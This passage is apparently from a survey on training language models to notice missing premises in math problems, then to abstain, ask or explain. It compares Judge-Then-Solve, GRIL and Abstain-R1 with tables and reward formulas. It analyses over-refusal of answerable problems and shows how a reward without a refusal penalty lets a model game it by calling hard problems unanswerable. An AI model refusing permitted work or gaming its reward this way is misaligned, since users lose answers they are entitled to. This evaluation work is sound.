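The source of the training problems made a large difference. With the same amount of data, Qwen3-8B scored 15.41 after training on TreeCut-style problems, 47.35 after training on SUM, and 51.73 after training on Tong and colleagues' own problems. The last dataset had an advantage because the same pipeline produced the benchmark. The TreeCut result is more informative because the model seems to have learned little from such uniform problems about gaps that look different.

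### The price in ordinary accuracy

Tong and colleagues also varied the share of training problems with a missing premise, using 10,000 problems and 100 training steps each time.

| Share with a missing premise | Missing-Premise Benchmark | GSM8K accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.28 | 92.49 | 63.33 |
| 30% | 43.79 | 90.14 | 60.83 |
| 50% | 53.19 | 82.10 | 52.56 |

Going from 10% to 50% raised the benchmark score by 25 points but lowered accuracy on the two sets of ordinary problems, GSM8K and AIME, by about 10 points each. The GSM8K drop is more reliable because the AIME set has only 30 problems. Some of the loss is probably over-refusal, but the accuracy figures alone don't distinguish refusals from wrong answers.

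A longer training run with 30% incomplete problems reduced the trade-off. Its benchmark score was 51.73, nearly as high as that of the short run with 50%, and its GSM8K accuracy was 91.50% instead of 82.10%. Compared with answer-only training of the same length, it lost 2.35 points on GSM8K and 0.42 on AIME. It matched answer-only training on LiveBench, a test of general ability, but scored 53.7 on SciBench, a set of university science problems, where answer-only training scored 56.0.

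### Deciding before solving

Gu and colleagues designed Judge-Then-Solve to address the detection-to-abstention gap, in which models detect a missing premise but answer anyway. The model first lists the information given and the question to be answered. It then checks whether anything necessary is missing and writes a verdict of ANSWERABLE or UNANSWERABLE. If the verdict is UNANSWERABLE, it must stop reasoning and tell the user what is missing. In one published example, Jenny gives away a third and a quarter of a pizza and eats two slices. The model responds that the number of slices left can't be calculated without the original number.

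Training starts with 1,091 example responses in this format and continues with reinforcement learning. The reward has four parts:

- **Format:** 1 point if the response follows the required structure.
- **Consistency:** 1 point if the final response matches the verdict, so that the model abstains after UNANSWERABLE and answers after ANSWERABLE.
- **Task:** 1 point for solving a complete problem or abstaining on an incomplete one, −1 for declining a complete problem, and 0 otherwise. This part applies only if the response earned the first two.
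- **Length:** up to 0.1 points either way, and only for failures. It favours shorter responses when the model should have abstained and longer ones when it failed to solve a complete problem.

On an incomplete problem, a well-formatted response earns 3 points if the model abstains and about 2 if it wrongly judges the problem answerable and answers it. The response earns the least, about 1 point, if the model judges the problem unanswerable but answers anyway.

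The table compares the original models, the same models with an instruction to check for missing information, and the trained models. The last column shows the percentage of all complete problems that a model solves, which is the share it answers multiplied by its correctness on those.

| Model | Method | Abstains, incomplete | Answers, complete | Correct when answering | Solves, of all complete |
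|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Original | 18.6 | 100.0 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Instruction | 52.7 | 99.6 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | Original | 21.1 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | Instruction | 65.8 | 98.8 | 94.0 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4 | 94.7 | 93.4 | 88.4 |

Gu and colleagues call the loss on complete problems mild, at 4 to 5 points by their measures. Over all complete problems, the loss is about 12 points for the first model and 9 for the second.

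Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often users leave out information. If all wrong responses are equally harmful, the trained models do better than the originals once about 15% of problems are incomplete. Trained Qwen3-30B does better than the version given an instruction only once about 40% are incomplete. In medicine, where an invented fact can do far more harm than a needless refusal, training would be worthwhile at a lower share of incomplete problems.

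The verdict itself helped R1-Distill much more than Qwen3-30B. Gu and colleagues also trained versions of both models with the same kind of warm-up and length reward but no separate verdict. In these versions, R1-Distill abstained on 61.1% of incomplete problems and Qwen3-30B on 69.2%. Adding the verdict raised the abstention rate by 27 points for R1-Distill but only 3 for Qwen3-30B. Gu and colleagues ran each training configuration once, so a 3-point difference could easily be chance.

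Example responses alone weren't enough. After the warm-up, Qwen3-30B answered only 76.8% of complete problems, and reinforcement learning brought most of the rest back.

Gu and colleagues also checked whether training on incomplete problems harms harder mathematics, using 450 problems from Omni-MATH. They gave each model eight attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. After plain reinforcement learning on complete and incomplete problems, the share solved rose from 86.44% to 86.89% for Qwen3-30B and from 76.67% to 77.78% for R1-Distill. Those gains are only two and five problems, so the training did no visible harm but did not clearly improve performance either. The test does not directly measure the effect of Judge-Then-Solve, which refuses more often than the models tested here.

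### Pausing and then carrying on

A model that stops at a missing premise still hasn't helped the user get an answer. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, trained small models to stop, receive the missing fact and finish the problem. Their method, GRIL, works as follows:

1. The model gets a problem. Half the training problems lack a sentence containing a necessary number.
2. It either answers or replies that the information is insufficient.
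3. If it correctly reports a gap, the training program supplies the deleted sentence and the conversation continues. If it answers an incomplete problem, the program gives negative feedback and lets it try again. A conversation can last four turns.
4. The model earns a reward for detecting the gap, which halves with each turn it wastes beforehand, and a larger one for then solving the problem. Asking for information on a complete problem costs it points.

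The table shows the percentage of incomplete GSM8K problems that three models eventually solved. "Prompt" means the instructions warned that information might be missing, and "examples" means supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

| Model | Original | Prompt | Examples | GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.8 | 21.0 | 31.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 20.6 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 41.3 | 66.7 | 63.6 | 72.8 |

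The smallest model improved most, partly because it became better at arithmetic. Its accuracy on complete GSM8K problems rose from 52.0% to 69.7%. After training, it detected 90.8% of the gaps and solved 61.6% of the incomplete problems. When it had detected a gap and received the missing fact, it solved 66.9% of problems, up from 37.3% before training. If that rate had stayed at 37.3%, it would have solved about 34% of the incomplete problems.

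Qiu and colleagues also tested models on an even mix of complete and incomplete problems. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's precision rose from 95.1% to 96.1%, which they take as evidence that it didn't become too cautious. But it also reported far more gaps, and its precision and recall imply that its over-refusal rate rose from about 2.2% to 3.5%. The 3-billion-parameter model's rate fell from about 2.5% to 1.7%. Both models' rates are low, and much lower than with Judge-Then-Solve, though the models and problems differ.

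The trained models also did better with difficult users. When users mixed the missing fact with off-topic remarks, training raised the smallest model's success rate from 12.8% to 47.2%. When users gave only evasive replies such as "Don't ask me", the rate rose from 62.5% to 86.7%, because the model more often stopped without inventing a value.

The main weakness, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the training program knows which fact is missing and supplies it. A real user may not know the fact, and may not realise that the model has made one up, in which case they wouldn't give negative feedback. Qiu and colleagues also didn't directly measure how good the models' requests were. A model that has learned to report insufficient information may still make a poor request, such as asking for James's age.

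### Explaining a refusal

Liang and colleagues trained a model, Abstain-R1, to decline unanswerable problems and explain what prevents an answer. They started with Qwen2.5 3B, trained it on 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, and then used reinforcement learning on a mixture in which about 30% of the problems were unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, the model earned 0.3 points for replying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explained what prevented an answer, as judged against a reference explanation. It lost 1 point for declining an answerable problem.

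Abstain-R1 declined 68.1% of unanswerable problems and correctly explained 55.1%, up from 9.4% and 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, declined 52.2% and correctly explained 46.5%. Without the reward for explanations, Abstain-R1 declined 64.5% and correctly explained 50.2%, so the reward added about five points to the explanation rate. The example responses had a much larger effect on explanations, since a version that skipped them declined 65.1% of unanswerable problems but correctly explained only 8.5%.

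Learning to abstain reduced Abstain-R1's accuracy on answerable problems by 10 points, judged against a version trained without unanswerable problems. That version reached 67.5% accuracy with 0.5% needless refusals, compared with 57.2% and 20.4% for Abstain-R1. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training preserved performance on answerable problems, since accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2% during training and needless refusals rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. That comparison is too generous, because training on mathematics improves a small model anyway.

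The penalty for needless refusals has a strong effect on this cost. Let u be the model's estimate that a problem is unanswerable, and c its chance of solving the problem if it is answerable. Ignoring the points for format and assuming that the explanation is correct, the average rewards are:

answering: (1 − u)c

declining, without a penalty: u

declining, with a penalty of 1: u − (1 − u) = 2u − 1

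On a hard problem with c = 0.1 and no penalty, declining has a higher expected score than answering once u exceeds 9%, so the model can earn points by calling hard problems unanswerable. With the penalty, u must exceed 52%. For an easy problem with c = 0.9, the thresholds are 47% without the penalty and 66% with it.

As expected, when Liang and colleagues removed the penalty, needless refusals rose from 20.4% to 36.2% and accuracy on answerable problems fell from 57.2% to 46.1%. The model also declined more unanswerable problems (82.4%, up from 68.1%), so it would have looked better on a test that contained only unanswerable problems.

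### When an instruction is enough

Prompting is cheaper than training and easier to undo, so it makes sense to try it first. Its results range from nearly useless to about as good as training.

In Tong and colleagues' experiments, prompting Qwen3-8B to express its uncertainty yielded a score of 9.58 on the Missing-Premise Benchmark, barely above the 8.66 from answer-only training. The prompt's wording may explain the low score. A model can be confident about its arithmetic and still have invented one of the numbers, so asking how sure it is doesn't necessarily make it check the premises. Gu and colleagues used an instruction to check the premises, and it did as well as plain reinforcement learning or slightly better.

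Examples in the prompt can help more than a warning. Liang and colleagues showed models five worked examples, including one unanswerable problem. With these examples, Qwen2.5 3B declined 59.2% of unanswerable problems, up from 9.4%, and explained 44.4% correctly, up from 0.6%. Qwen2.5 7B declined slightly fewer than before but explained 36.7% correctly, up from 2.3%. Some of these gains may come from learning the required reply, since a refusal counted only if the model put "I don't know" in a fixed format.

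A prompt can also reduce accuracy. When Madiraju instructed a small model to label each question before responding, its accuracy on answerable questions fell by more than 20 points. Judge-Then-Solve also asks for a verdict before the solution, so a small model may need training to use such a step.

### Checking the gain

A developer who trains a model to ask or abstain will nearly always see a higher score on problems like those in the training set. The following checks help to establish whether the model has become more useful:

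1. **Choose fair comparisons.** Test the original model, the original with an instruction to check the premises, and a model trained for just as long on complete problems only. The last of these shows what the new training costs.
2. **Run the clean twins.** Report the over-refusal rate and the share of all clean problems solved, including those the model declines. Include hard problems, because those are the ones a badly balanced reward teaches it to refuse. If a model declines none of 300 clean problems, its true over-refusal rate is probably below 1%.
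3. **Keep some types of defect out of training.** New problems with the same kind of deletion aren't enough. After training on deleted numbers, test on missing relationships, contradictions, recoverable gaps and irrelevant statements.
4. **Use a different judge and a different rubric.** A model can learn phrasings that its training judge likes. Liang and colleagues used a small verifier for the reward and o4-mini for the evaluation, although DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference explanations for both. Tong and colleagues used the same five categories in training and testing. They accept that their margin over "I don't know" training holds only under that rubric.
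5. **Have people read the responses.** Give them old and new responses in random order, without saying which is which. Ask whether the model invented a fact, whether a refusal was necessary, and whether an answer to its question would settle the problem.
6. **Repeat the training.** Asking one trained model the same questions three times shows how much its responses vary. It doesn't show whether a second training run would produce an equally good model.

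Suppose a developer trains a model on problems with deleted numbers and gets these results, in per cent:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean problems solved | 90 | 88 |
| Deleted number, good response | 30 | 80 |
| Missing relationship, good response | 30 | 40 |
| Recoverable gap, solved | 80 | 60 |

The last two rows suggest that the model has mostly learned to stop when a number seems to be absent, although the first two rows alone would suggest a great success with little drawback. The model has improved only a little on missing relationships, and it now declines problems where it used to work out the missing number. Adding problems with recoverable gaps to the training set, and rewarding the model for solving them, would directly address the result in the last row. The developer would then need to keep another type of defect out of training for testing.

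It helps to set limits on the losses before training, for example no more than 2 points on clean problems and none on recoverable gaps. Otherwise, the 50-point gain may tempt researchers to decide afterwards that the losses are acceptable. The limits should depend on the use. More needless questions are acceptable from a system that answers questions about medicines than from one that helps with homework, but users will soon stop reading the questions if the medical system asks one about every prescription, even when nothing is missing.
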